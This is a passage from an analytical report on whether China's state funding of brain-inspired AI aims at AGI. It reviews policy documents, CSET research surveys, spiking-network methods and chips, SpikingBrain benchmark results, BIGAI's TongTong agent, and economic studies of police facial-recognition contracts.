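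The 2017 plan contains much more about the brain. Hannas and Chang counted 27 uses of the word "brain" and about 20 of the Chinese term for "brain-inspired". Two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory are related to the brain. One covers computing modelled on the brain's perception, learning and memory, and the other covers systems that combine human and machine intelligence. The State Council also wanted "major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence". The state almost certainly meant to support brain-inspired AI, but the passages that Hannas and Chang quote don't describe it as the way to reach AGI.

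The term reached China's top leadership in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, called on the country to "attach importance to" developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, to create an environment for innovation and to guard against risks. The timing suggests that the leaders were thinking at least partly of language models. Beijing's city measures followed within a month.

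Both sides use the Politburo's next study session on AI, in April 2025, as evidence. Johnson stresses Xi Jinping's call to "win the advantage" and to advance basic theory. Rinehart stresses the call for an "application-oriented approach" in the state broadcaster's headline and Xi's remarks on upgrading traditional industries. Both quote the coverage accurately, and neither quotes Xi using the term AGI. The session supports the claim, which Johnson also makes, that Beijing wants research and applications together, but it can't show how much of the research is meant to reach AGI.

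The AI Plus plan of August 2025 fits the economic reading better. The State Council wrote that AI would "reshape human production and life patterns" and called for an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The passages Johnson quotes from the plan don't contain the term AGI. He argues that the plan in effect makes "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation, because it promotes AI agents and foundation models and sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. But a country could meet the numerical targets for 2027 and 2030 with systems far below human level, because they are adoption rates (over 70% and over 90%) for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications.

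The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 supports the first side more, since it includes exploring paths to AGI. In Chinese policy, "explore" usually lets ministries and local governments try something without committing them to a result. The wording still matters because it allows for more than one path, which gives brain-inspired AI an official place alongside language models. But the plan also calls for expanding AI Plus, which has far more definite tasks than AGI.

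Local policy documents link brain-inspired research to general AI most directly. Beijing's 2023 measures list brain-inspired intelligence and embodied AI (AI that learns by acting in its surroundings) among the new paths to general AI. They also support research on how nerve cells connect and encode information, to find new ways to train neural networks. In April 2025 Shanghai named brain-inspired intelligence one of five fields in its general AI programme.

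Local governments often repeat the central government's latest slogans, partly because officials want to show loyalty and attract central money. The spread of "general AI" through city and provincial plans after April 2023 may therefore reflect one sentence from the Politburo more than many separate decisions. The city of Beijing is a partial exception, because it helped to found BIGAI in 2020, well before the term was fashionable.

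### How CSET searched the research record

Official plans may not lead to actual research, so a 2020 CSET study by Hannas and colleagues also examined 12 papers by leading Chinese researchers, several of whom helped to shape the brain programme. Zeng Yi and two colleagues wrote in 2016 that brain-inspired research would eventually "reach and go beyond human-level intelligence". A paper on the China Brain Project, led by the neuroscientist Pu Muming, described the goal as a general AI that could handle many tasks and adapt itself.

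These papers are the clearest evidence that some of the people behind the programme saw it as a route to AGI, but scientists also write papers like these when they want a government to fund their field. Chinese neuroscientists had the same reasons to make bold claims as the Human Brain Project's founder. A survey by the same CSET team found that 74% of Chinese AI scientists expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI, rising to 83% among specialists in the field. The specialists have more to gain from believing this, although they may also know more about it.

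The same project classified a larger set of 561 Chinese papers, of which 352 fell into one or more categories such as attention, planning, memory and neuromorphic computing. Hannas and Chang also counted 30 institutes whose main work was brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. Some were outside the main centres, in cities such as Xiamen, Hefei and Suzhou.

NSFC's funding categories show that the state was willing to fund this work. In January 2018 the foundation recognised AI as an independent field and gave nine subcategories to AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience. They range from models of attention, learning and memory to neuromorphic chips and BCIs. Scientists use the categories to direct their proposals, but the categories don't show how much money is available. By the foundation's own count in that period, all AI research, including the nine subcategories,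 received only 1.2% of its main grant programme.

In 2023, CSET published *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a more ambitious search for work that might lead to AGI. The team searched journal databases and the internet for the years 2018 to 2022, using Chinese and English terms for 12 topics, including common sense, robot navigation, learning from few examples and brain-like hardware. They found about 500 papers. They excluded pure neuroscience and studies that used AI only to analyse brain data.

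The team then scored the remaining papers to decide which authors to follow up. A paper received two points for an expert's approval and one point each for national funding, a highly ranked journal, many citations and many downloads. About a third of the papers reached the required three points, and the team found some 130 more by searching for other work by their authors. Further searches of conference proceedings, institute websites and NSFC funding codes brought the collection to 850.

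The papers covered all 12 topics and had more than 2,000 authors. Another 61 papers discussed AGI without addressing a specific problem. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine.

The 850 papers show that many Chinese scientists work on abilities that current AI lacks, but not how important this work is within Chinese AI, because the team deliberately removed thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and surveillance. The team also chose the topics itself, so a paper on robot navigation counts as a step towards AGI even if its authors were only trying to improve a robot. A similar search of American research would probably find many papers too, but CSET did not make that comparison. The team acknowledges that the collection doesn't represent Chinese AI research in general and that outsiders couldn't reproduce its expert's choices.

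CSET attributes 587 of the papers in its study, about 70%, to five institutions in Beijing, but this figure is probably too high. It is the sum of the institutions' separate totals: 153 for Peking University, 152 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, 139 for Tsinghua University, 104 for the academy's university and 39 for BIGAI. A paper with authors at two of these institutions seems to count twice. Such papers are likely to be common, since BIGAI works closely with both Peking and Tsinghua universities, and the director of the Institute of Automation also runs the AI school at the academy's university. Beijing may still be the leading centre, but its share could be well below 70%.

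### Chinese criticism of large language models

The 2025 study by Hannas and colleagues found considerable doubt among leading Chinese scientists that language models would soon produce AGI. If they expected that, brain-inspired research would look like a distraction. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, compared China's progress in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. He thinks making the models larger won't give them an understanding of causes or a cognitive architecture (an organised set of mental functions). Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that language models need too much data and computing power, lose old skills and don't detect their own errors.

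The critics disagree about what should come next. Zeng Yi, who builds spiking networks, thinks the next system must mirror the brain's structure. Pu Muming and Xu Bo, who heads the Institute of Automation, suggest improving or replacing backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from an error to adjust every connection that contributed to it. They would use rules closer to those of living nerve cells, where the timing of pulses helps determine which connections strengthen. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine language models with brain-inspired systems and with robots that learn from their surroundings.

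Tang Jie doubts that larger models alone will guarantee general AI, but he founded the language-model company Zhipu and thinks that scaling up language models "still has a long way to go". He sees the brain as a source of ideas rather than a design to copy. Scientists like Tang can criticise language models while working mostly on them.

Hannas and colleagues also searched for papers that mention both general AI and language models. They found 35 in CSET's database and 43 on the web, and rejected 15 as off topic. They then had an expert highlight 24 of the remaining 63 as attempts to deal with the models' weaknesses. Only three of the 24 titles mention brain-inspired methods. Several others are about improving language models through more efficient fine-tuning or better prompts, which researchers everywhere try to do. Six of the 24 papers are by Zhu Songchun, a prominent critic of language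 models, and his collaborators.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that China has influential scientists who want alternatives. It gives much less support to the claim that China has a diverse strategy while the United States has a "monoculture". American researchers make many of the same criticisms, as the study reports, and Chinese companies have invested heavily in language models. Some of the criticisms are also out of date, because models have become much better at mathematics and multi-step reasoning since most of these scientists spoke, though that doesn't settle whether the same methods can lead to AGI.

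### The Wuhan pilot

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) presents the city's AI work as a large practical test of an alternative. Wuhan, a manufacturing and university city about 700 miles from Beijing, has two related projects. The first began in May 2021, when the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform to bring AI into the city's industry and research. The second began in November 2022, when Peking University led the creation of a new AI institute in the same zone. Zhu Songchun is the institute's chief scientist.

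The project's designers think an AI system has to act and learn from the results to become truly general, and that reading a fixed collection of text isn't enough. Wuhan's factories, offices and public services would give AI useful work and a steady supply of experience. As it learned from that experience, it would do the work better, be given more to do and so learn more. Hannas and colleagues think this cycle is meant to turn the city's AI into AGI. The designers also want to give the AI built-in values, which CSET expects to be the Party's.

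The main tool is a "large-scale social simulator", and Zhu presented its first version in October 2024. It combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a three-dimensional model of a city. Software agents with their own needs and motives interact in the model, and planners can test a policy on them before applying it to people. A BIGAI researcher said in March 2025 that the virtual society contained millions of people. Zhu expects the simulator to help manage very large cities, including by monitoring how their populations move.

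The simulator learns from data about Wuhan, but its agents still act in a model rather than in the real city. Their mistakes have no physical consequences, and the designers' assumptions limit what can happen. The uses Zhu describes are also practical, and a city government could want a tool for planning and surveillance without caring whether it ever leads to AGI. Hannas and colleagues describe the developers' plans in detail but report no test in which experience in Wuhan made a system better at unfamiliar tasks.

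The other project relies on more conventional technology. Its main system is Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of input, such as text and images, and reportedly has 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It runs at the Wuhan AI Computing Center, which expanded from 100 to 400 petaflops between 2021 and September 2024 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). If these figures refer to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, 400 petaflops roughly equals 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. By September 2024 the centre was also serving about 300 companies. Wuhan has other, larger centres, but they have their own users.

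State support for the simulator is less certain than CSET suggests. Hannas and colleagues cite as confirmation a January 2025 NSFC guide that invites research on realistic simulations with many agents, but the passage they quote mentions neither Wuhan nor a social simulator. The guide is more important because it shows a national agency offering money specifically for AGI research, including work on humanlike learning.

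CSET expects Beijing to extend the Wuhan system to the rest of the country if it shows promise. One of the institutes involved describes its mission as "serving the whole country", and China often tests a policy in one city first. But many local pilots never expand, and such institutes often use ambitious slogans. The pilot is only loosely connected with brain-inspired AI in the strict sense. Zhu wants machines with humanlike abilities and motives, but he doesn't need them to copy the activity of nerve cells. CSET mentions that two brain science centres are in the same development zone, which is weak evidence that they work together.

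### What would favour each reading

Chinese public bodies fund brain-inspired AI partly as a possible route to AGI. Beijing and Shanghai have described it that way, and in its 2021 call the national brain programme asked for an open platform for developing and testing AGI. The policy documents don't show that this route has a large budget or that the state expects early results. They are even weaker evidence of a race, because a government can pay for several approaches as a precaution without hurrying any of them.

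China's support for several routes may mean that its government does not think AGI is close, since a government that did would probably concentrate its money and chips on the most advanced method, currently the language model. But it may also be a response to export controls, which limit China's supply of chips and would give even a government determined to reach AGI first good reason to look for a method that needs fewer of them.

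Large announced budgets are also inconclusive. Hannas and Chang report that a "brain intelligence" park in Shanghai, set up in 2018, had a budget of $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI, with another $2.85 billion promised in 2020. The $1.5 billion is roughly 25 times the estimated AI funding in the 2021 brain call. If researchers received it, brain-inspired AI would be a much larger state priority than the national programme suggests. But such budgets often include land and buildings, so the park's actual spending would be better evidence.

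The allocation of advanced chips would be better evidence than any plan. The AGI reading would gain a lot of support if the state gave a large share of its scarce chips to institutes with no product to sell, to train general systems. The economic reading would gain support if most of the chips went to factories, hospitals and government services. Project targets could also help, because a ministry that wants AGI would probably test whether a system can learn unfamiliar tasks, while one that wants economic growth can count users, sales and registered devices.

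Continued state funding for brain-inspired models that remained worse than language models at every practical task would be another sign, since it would be hard to explain unless officials were hoping for a later breakthrough. Continued funding for low-power neuromorphic chips would fit either reading, because the chips are useful in drones and sensors. Governments keep strategic research secret, so some of this evidence may never become public, and a lack of published AGI projects would be only weak evidence that none exist.

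## Laboratory results: what brain-inspired AI has achieved

Chinese state-funded teams have published enough results on brain-inspired AI for others to judge their work. Chinese laboratories have built chips, a computer with 2 billion artificial neurons, language models and a simulated child. The best-supported gains are in speed, and there is some evidence of lower energy use. The language models mostly score lower on ability than the ordinary models their builders started from, and far lower than frontier models.

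### How a spiking network computes

Each unit in a spiking network keeps a running total, its membrane potential, named after the voltage across a nerve cell's outer membrane. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" design, inputs raise the potential, some of it leaks away at every time step, and the unit sends a pulse when the potential reaches a threshold. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, write the rule like this:

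v(t+1) = λ · (1 − s(t)) · v(t) + v_reset · s(t) + x(t+1)

s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ V_th, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the potential, x is the new input, and λ is the share of the potential that carries over from one step to the next. V_th is the threshold, and s is the output, which is 1 for a pulse and 0 for no pulse. After a pulse, the factor (1 − s) removes the old potential and the unit starts again from v_reset, usually 0. A "soft reset" instead subtracts the threshold from the potential and keeps any excess.

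Suppose λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and an input of 0.4 arrives at every step. The potential starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.72 at the second step, about 0.98 at the third, and about 1.18 at the fourth, so the unit fires and resets. If each input were below 0.2, the leak would keep the potential under the threshold and the unit would never fire. The unit therefore fires in response to inputs that arrive close together, but not to weak ones.

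Sparse firing can save energy in two ways. In an ordinary network, the hardware multiplies each input by the strength, or weight, of its connection and adds up the results. A pulse always equals 1, so the hardware only needs to add the weight, and it can skip connections that carry no pulse. Pan and colleagues use published estimates of 0.23 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an 8-bit multiplication and addition, and about 0.03 for an addition alone. By these estimates, if 100 of a unit's 1,000 connections carry a pulse, the arithmetic takes 3 picojoules instead of 230.

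That calculation leaves out the energy used to move data. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) points out that fetching weights from memory and moving signals around a chip often take more energy than the arithmetic. A spiking network may spread one calculation over several time steps and fetch the same weights each time, which can cancel the energy saving.

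Earlier estimates disagreed for similar reasons. *Computing with hardware neurons* (2016) found that spiking hardware matched or beat ordinary hardware on basic operations, but that complete spiking systems used much more energy because they needed long series of pulses to represent a number. Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022) estimated in *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* that their spiking networks were 6 to 8 times more efficient than ordinary equivalents, and remarked that few studies had proven such claims. The saving depends on how rarely the units fire and how well the chip avoids unnecessary memory access, so one network's figure is a poor guide to another's.

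### Training a network of pulses

Ordinary networks learn by backpropagation, which relies on calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the output. Pulses make this difficult. Raising a unit's potential from 0.4 to 0.5 does not change its output if the threshold is 1, and at the threshold the output jumps from 0 to 1. The slope, or gradient, is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it provides no useful signal for training.

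One solution is the surrogate gradient, which Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) describe in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*. The network still sends all-or-nothing pulses when it runs, but during training the software replaces the missing slope with a smooth substitute. *Robust and accelerated single-spike spiking neural network training* (2022) uses 1/(10|V| + 1)², where V is the distance from the threshold. In the example above, the substitute slope is about 0.02 at the first step, when the potential is 0.4, and 0.65 at the third, when the unit is about to fire. Training therefore mostly changes the units that were close to firing.

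The substitute isn't the true gradient, and a badly chosen one can shrink to nothing as it passes back through many layers. *Direct Training High-Performance Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), a review, describes a version that adjusts its shape during training to avoid this. The method works well in practice, although researchers don't yet fully understand why.

The other solution is to train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one. An ordinary unit outputs a number such as 2.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the converted unit represents this as 2.6 ÷ 0.5 = 5.2, rounded to 5 pulses. Those 5 pulses stand for 2.5, so a little precision is lost. The converted unit can also send 5 in binary, as 101, using two pulses over three time steps. Conversion takes little computation because the network has already learned its task, but this also makes a converted network's abilities poor evidence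 that spiking networks learn well.

### Chips and large machines

The US government funded one of the first large neuromorphic chips, IBM's TrueNorth (2014), through DARPA's SyNAPSE programme, which began in 2008. IBM's long-term goal was a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) that would run on one kilowatt. A TrueNorth chip had a ten-thousandth of those neurons and used about 70 milliwatts to identify people and vehicles in video. Other chips could already do this task, but TrueNorth used far less energy. Its 2023 successor, NorthPole, also follows the brain in placing memory beside the computing units, but it runs ordinary neural networks instead of ones that communicate in pulses.

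The Human Brain Project supported SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester with a million simple processor cores of the kind found in mobile phones. It simulates spiking networks in software, mainly for neuroscience and robotics. Its builders wanted to run brain models at the speed of a real brain, so a low score on an AI test would not mean it had failed.

Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip was aimed more directly at AGI, and the title of the 2019 *Nature* paper describing it presented it as a step in that direction. Tianjic can run spiking and ordinary neural networks side by side. In the main demonstration, a single chip controlled a riderless bicycle, keeping it upright, following a person, avoiding obstacles and obeying spoken commands. The demonstration showed that the two kinds of network could work together on one small chip, but each network had a narrow task, and none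 had to learn an unfamiliar one.

Zhejiang University has focused on building large systems. In 2020 it used its second-generation Darwin chips to build a computer with about 120 million neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has. The August 2025 successor, Darwin Monkey, contains 960 third-generation chips. The university developed these chips with Alibaba and the state-funded Zhejiang Lab, according to TechBriefly (2025). The researchers hope that neuroscientists will use the machine for simulations and that it will be a step towards AGI, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*.

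| System | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (one chip) | 2014 | 1 million | 256 million | 0.07 W |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | Up to 1 billion (design goal) | Depends on the model | Up to about 100,000 W |
| Tianjic (one chip) | 2019 | 40,000 | 10 million | – |
| Hala Point (Intel) | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | 2,000 W |

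Darwin Monkey has more neurons than the previous record holder, Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, but Hala Point still has more synapses. Neither count measures ability, since a machine can have billions of units and no useful way to train them.

The comparison with a monkey also overstates the machine's scale. A macaque's whole brain has about 6 billion neurons, each typically with thousands of synapses, while Darwin Monkey has about 50 per neuron. It uses 2,000 watts, or roughly 0.9 millionths of a watt per neuron, which is 3,000 to 4,000 times the figure for a human brain running on 20–25 watts. For a computer of this size, 2,000 watts is still low, but the figure comes from the researchers and means little without a task and a rival machine to compare it with.

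The claims about thinking are the weakest. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports the researchers' claim that Darwin Monkey is the first brain-like computer to combine advanced thinking with vision, hearing and language. TechBriefly adds that, according to the university, the computer has generated content, reasoned logically and done mathematics. A small language model on a laptop can do all of these, so judging whether Darwin Monkey does them well would require test scores.

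### SpikingBrain

The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has published the most detailed test results. It released its first SpikingBrain language models in September 2025, with support from the academy, NSFC and the city of Beijing. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters, and the larger has 76 billion, of which it uses about 12 billion at a time.

Pan and colleagues built both models from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model from Alibaba. They trained the converted version on about 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which they say is about 2% of the data a comparable new model needs. However, Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 18 trillion tokens, so the saving applies to adapting an existing model, not to creating one.

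They made two main changes. The first was to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times as much computation. In SpikingBrain-7B, half the layers use only the last 4,000 tokens, while the other half compress all the text so far into a memory of fixed size. The second change was to add spike coding, which turns the numbers inside the model into pulse counts, as in the conversion example above. To make this practical, the team dropped the leak from the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

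On a text of 1 million tokens, SpikingBrain-7B produced its first token 26.5 times faster than Qwen. The better-known claim, a speed-up of over 100 times at 4 million tokens, is partly an extrapolation, because the team couldn't run Qwen on texts that long and estimated its time from a curve. The advantage disappears on shorter texts. In one single-chip test on a text of 32,000 tokens, SpikingBrain took 8.5 seconds and Qwen took 8.0.

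The pulses contributed nothing to this speed. In a separate experiment, the team converted a smaller Qwen model with different combinations of the changes. The new attention mechanism alone cut the wait on a 128,000-token text from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds. Spike coding alone left the wait at 12.6 seconds, because ordinary graphics chips process the pulse counts as whole numbers and run no faster when there are no pulses. The new attention mechanism also reduced the small model's success at finding a fact hidden in an 8,000-token text from 98% to 44%. Pan and colleagues think better training data would narrow that gap.

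The team estimated that spike coding would cut the energy used for arithmetic by 97.7% compared with 16-bit calculation and by 85% compared with 8-bit calculation. They acknowledge that this estimate assumes ideal hardware and leaves out the control circuits that a pulse-driven chip needs.

The most useful result for China may be that the team trained both models on hundreds of chips from MetaX, a Chinese company. One run continued for more than two weeks without interruption. In a test, a MetaX chip reached 77–93% of the speed of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Training on Chinese chips matters under American export controls, but it has little to do with the brain, and an ordinary language model could benefit just as much.

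In April 2026 the successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), converted a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, into a 5-billion-parameter model with only 14 billion tokens of initial retraining. Some layers keep exact access to selected earlier passages, which should help with the recall problem. On texts of 4 million tokens, the new model produced its first token 10 times sooner than Qwen3-4B, and this time the team measured both models.

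The table compares both generations with the ordinary models they came from. The scores are percentages, measured on the models before spike coding.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 65.8 | 74.2 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 69.8 | 81.6 | – | – |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 67.9 |
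| GSM8K (school mathematics) | – | – | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | – | – | 65.9 | 62.1 |
| RULER (use of 32,000-token texts) | – | – | 50.9 | 62.3 |

SpikingBrain2.0 scored higher than its parent model on reasoning puzzles and lower on the other tests here. Its scores fell most on long texts, which its designers recommend it for. Spike coding lowered scores by a further 1.2 percentage points on average in the 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.4 in the newer one. Most of the lost ability therefore comes from the new attention mechanism rather than spike coding.

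Pan and colleagues also designed a circuit for SpikingBrain2.0's pulses and simulated it. The simulated circuit used 46–48% less power than an 8-bit circuit and took up 71% less space. This is better evidence than the 2025 calculation, which estimated an 85% saving. Lower power doesn't guarantee an equal saving in energy, because the circuit receives each number as a series of up to seven steps and may take longer to finish a task.

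### TongTong and its test

TongTong, BIGAI's simulated little girl, is brain-inspired only in the "weak" sense, since it doesn't copy nerve cells. It lives in simulated homes with realistic physics. According to the abstract of the ICLR conference talk *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a built-in system of values gives the agent desires and goals, from which it generates plans and actions. TongTong is supposed to find things to do without being asked, unlike a chatbot, which normally waits for a request.

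BIGAI first showed the agent in 2024. Beijing government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) reported that the city's Zhongguancun Forum had named it one of the year's ten most significant achievements. It quoted BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, as saying TongTong could grasp a person's intentions and help without being asked. The city helped to found BIGAI, so the award is not an independent assessment. Version 3.0 followed in March 2026. Smartotics' *TongTong 3.0* (2026), a web article that relays Chinese financial news, credits it with "unprecedented" spatial, cognitive and social intelligence, but this claim should carry little weight because the article is a launch announcement.

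The institute has also proposed a test for such agents. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed list of questions can't reveal general intelligence, and that an agent should have to act in a changing physical and social setting. The test has five levels and examines values as well as abilities. Its simulator can generate unlimited new tasks, which makes the test harder to pass by memorising answers. BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* scores vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and values against the stages of child development, and ranks AI models on household tasks.

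The Tong test is a reasonable idea and covers skills that written exams miss. But BIGAI designs both the agent and the test, and its simulated homes may favour agents that were trained in similar ones. In an interview for Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel said such tests are useful for trying out unfinished systems but aren't definitive measures, because general intelligence isn't as precisely defined as temperature.

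### Comparison with frontier models

Of the brain-inspired systems, only the language models have test results that allow a direct comparison with frontier models. The larger SpikingBrain model scored 73.6% on MMLU. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and about 70% for its predecessor. Laboratories run the test differently, which could change these figures by a few points, but not enough to close the gap with GPT-4.

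The gap is wider in difficult mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, the reasoning version of SpikingBrain2.0 solved 23% of the problems, while a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 73%. Further training with the Qwen model as a teacher raised SpikingBrain2.0's score to 43%. OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers of frontier models have since moved on to much harder problems.

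Frontier models are far larger than SpikingBrain2.0, which explains part of the difference. Size doesn't explain why SpikingBrain2.0 does worse than Qwen3-4B, which is slightly smaller. Nothing in these results suggests that pulses have given a language model an ability that ordinary models lack.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Many laboratories have trained spiking networks with surrogate gradients, so the method is well established. Other companies and universities have also built language models with attention methods that need less computation and found them faster on long texts, which makes SpikingBrain's speed-up believable. The institute has published its code, but no outside team appears to have reproduced its speed or energy figures. Outside researchers have worked with IBM's TrueNorth, Manchester's SpiNNaker and Intel's chips. Claims about what Darwin Monkey and TongTong can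 do still rest on their makers' own accounts.

The best independent evidence on ability comes from *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026), which studied a different spiking model. The researchers trained spiking models from scratch, so the results don't depend on what an ordinary model had already learned. For comparison, they trained two kinds of ordinary model on the same data. One was a standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, and the other was RWKV, a design that needs less computing and on which they based the spiking version. They repeated this with four amounts of computing, from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations.

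The spiking models predicted text less accurately at every size. With the smallest amount of computing, pulses added 0.34 nats to the prediction error, so the model gave the correct next token about 29% less probability on average. With the largest amount, they added 0.23 nats, or about 20% less probability. The RWKV design added about another 0.16 nats at every size. With both losses, the spiking model trained with 10¹⁹ operations was still slightly worse than a Transformer trained with a tenth as much computing.

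The units also fired more often as training went on, levelling off when about 36% of them were active. Much of the expected energy saving depends on units not firing, so better training may reduce it.

### Is it too early to judge?

Supporters of brain-inspired AI can reply that ordinary language models have had vastly more money, data and engineering, so low scores are weak evidence of what the approach could achieve. Pan and colleagues attribute their model's remaining gap in following instructions mainly to the amount and quality of their training data. The whole conversion of their language model took about 4,700 hours on A100 chips, or roughly $9,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Ordinary neural networks also looked unpromising for decades before large datasets and fast chips made them work.

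The reply is fair for frontier models, since nobody should expect a model converted for $9,000 to match one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But SpikingBrain also benefited from Alibaba's much larger investment in Qwen, so its low budget does not excuse losing some of what Qwen had learned. Neuromorphic hardware has not lacked funding either, since DARPA, the European Union, IBM, Intel and the Chinese state have paid for it for years.

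Saunders and colleagues provide the strongest support for waiting, because they found that the disadvantage of using pulses shrank steadily as the amount of computing increased. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at about 10²² operations, though RWKV's own disadvantage would remain. They caution that nobody has tested whether the trend continues, and many such trends flatten out.

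A test at that scale would be affordable. An A100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would take about 22,000 hours to perform 10²² operations, which would cost about $45,000. Spiking networks run inefficiently on ordinary chips, and a proper study would need several models, but even 50 times that cost would be only about $2 million. China's 2021 call for brain research projects probably set aside around $60 million for AI, so lack of money is not a good reason to leave this question open.

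## Statistical studies: what state money changes in firms and research

Economists try to estimate what state money changes by comparing firms that received state support with similar firms that received less or none. Laboratory results alone can't show this, because they don't show what a team would have achieved without the money. Much of this work on AI concerns China, where official records list government contracts, new software and the shareholders of registered firms. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman are the core team behind three of the main studies.

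### Police contracts and government data

Chinese police forces hire companies to run facial recognition on surveillance video, and the work gives those companies images they couldn't buy. A 2018 contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can train an algorithm on such images for the police and then adapt it for sale to shops. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tests whether access to this data leads firms to develop more commercial products.

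The study linked nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, and counted each firm's new products in the official software register. The main comparison covers about 900 firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency. A contract counted as data-rich if the agency's prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) had more new surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and as data-scarce otherwise. Both groups gained revenue and a government customer, so any difference in their later output should mostly reflect the difference in data.

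Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, after adjustment for earlier differences between them. This difference equals 20.2% of their output before the contract. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The same firms also released 2.9 more products for government, so police work did not simply take engineers away from commercial projects.

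Firms with data-scarce contracts also grew, adding about 5.8 commercial products over the three years, so most of the growth after a police contract came without the extra data. Some of that growth might have happened even without a contract, since growing firms are more likely to win one.

The study's main weakness is that the contracts were not assigned at random. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had average capital of $35.3 million, compared with $19.9 million for the others. However, the two groups' output followed similar trends before the contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for firm size, contract value and local income, or left out Beijing and Shanghai. A second weakness is that they did not see what data each firm received and had to infer it from the number of cameras. The study is therefore good evidence that government data helps facial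 recognition firms, but it provides little evidence of the effect of government money.

### Unrest, surveillance and new software

In a second study, *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined why local governments buy facial recognition technology and how the purchases affect the industry. They combined the contract records with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its public security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter.

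Unrest and purchases could both rise for some other reason, such as rapid local growth. To deal with this, the team used only the unrest that weather predicted, because thunder or heavy rain can affect whether a protest takes place but shouldn't by itself make the police buy software. This gave a larger estimated effect of about 0.35–0.38. That figure partly depends on a random step in the calculation, and the median over 100 repetitions was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

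The purchases also seem to have helped limit unrest. Weather that normally favours unrest had about a quarter less effect where public security agencies had previously bought one standard deviation more AI.

The team also looked at firms' first contracts from public security agencies in places with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of such a contract, a firm had released about ten more software products, including commercial ones, an increase of 48.6%. The firm's likelihood of starting to export tripled, though from a low base, since the researchers found only 176 export deals among all the firms. The ten products aren't comparable with the 1.9 in the earlier study, because they reflect everything a contract brings, such as revenue, data and reputation, while the 1.9 measures only the advantage of a data-rich contract over a data-scarce one.

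Beraja and colleagues infer a political motive from the timing of a contract, since agencies don't state one. They also call the new software "frontier innovation", although they acknowledge in a footnote that the products are generally "micro-inventions". Their conclusion that demand for political control can support a commercial industry is well supported for facial recognition up to 2020. They do not claim that repression is the main source of China's strength in AI.

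### From central seed money to a stake in a firm

Guidance funds buy part of a firm rather than paying it for a product, as government contracts do. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe the usual structure as a limited partnership. A government agency is the general partner, which makes the investment decisions and can veto a deal. State-owned firms and banks are often the limited partners, who supply money without running the fund.

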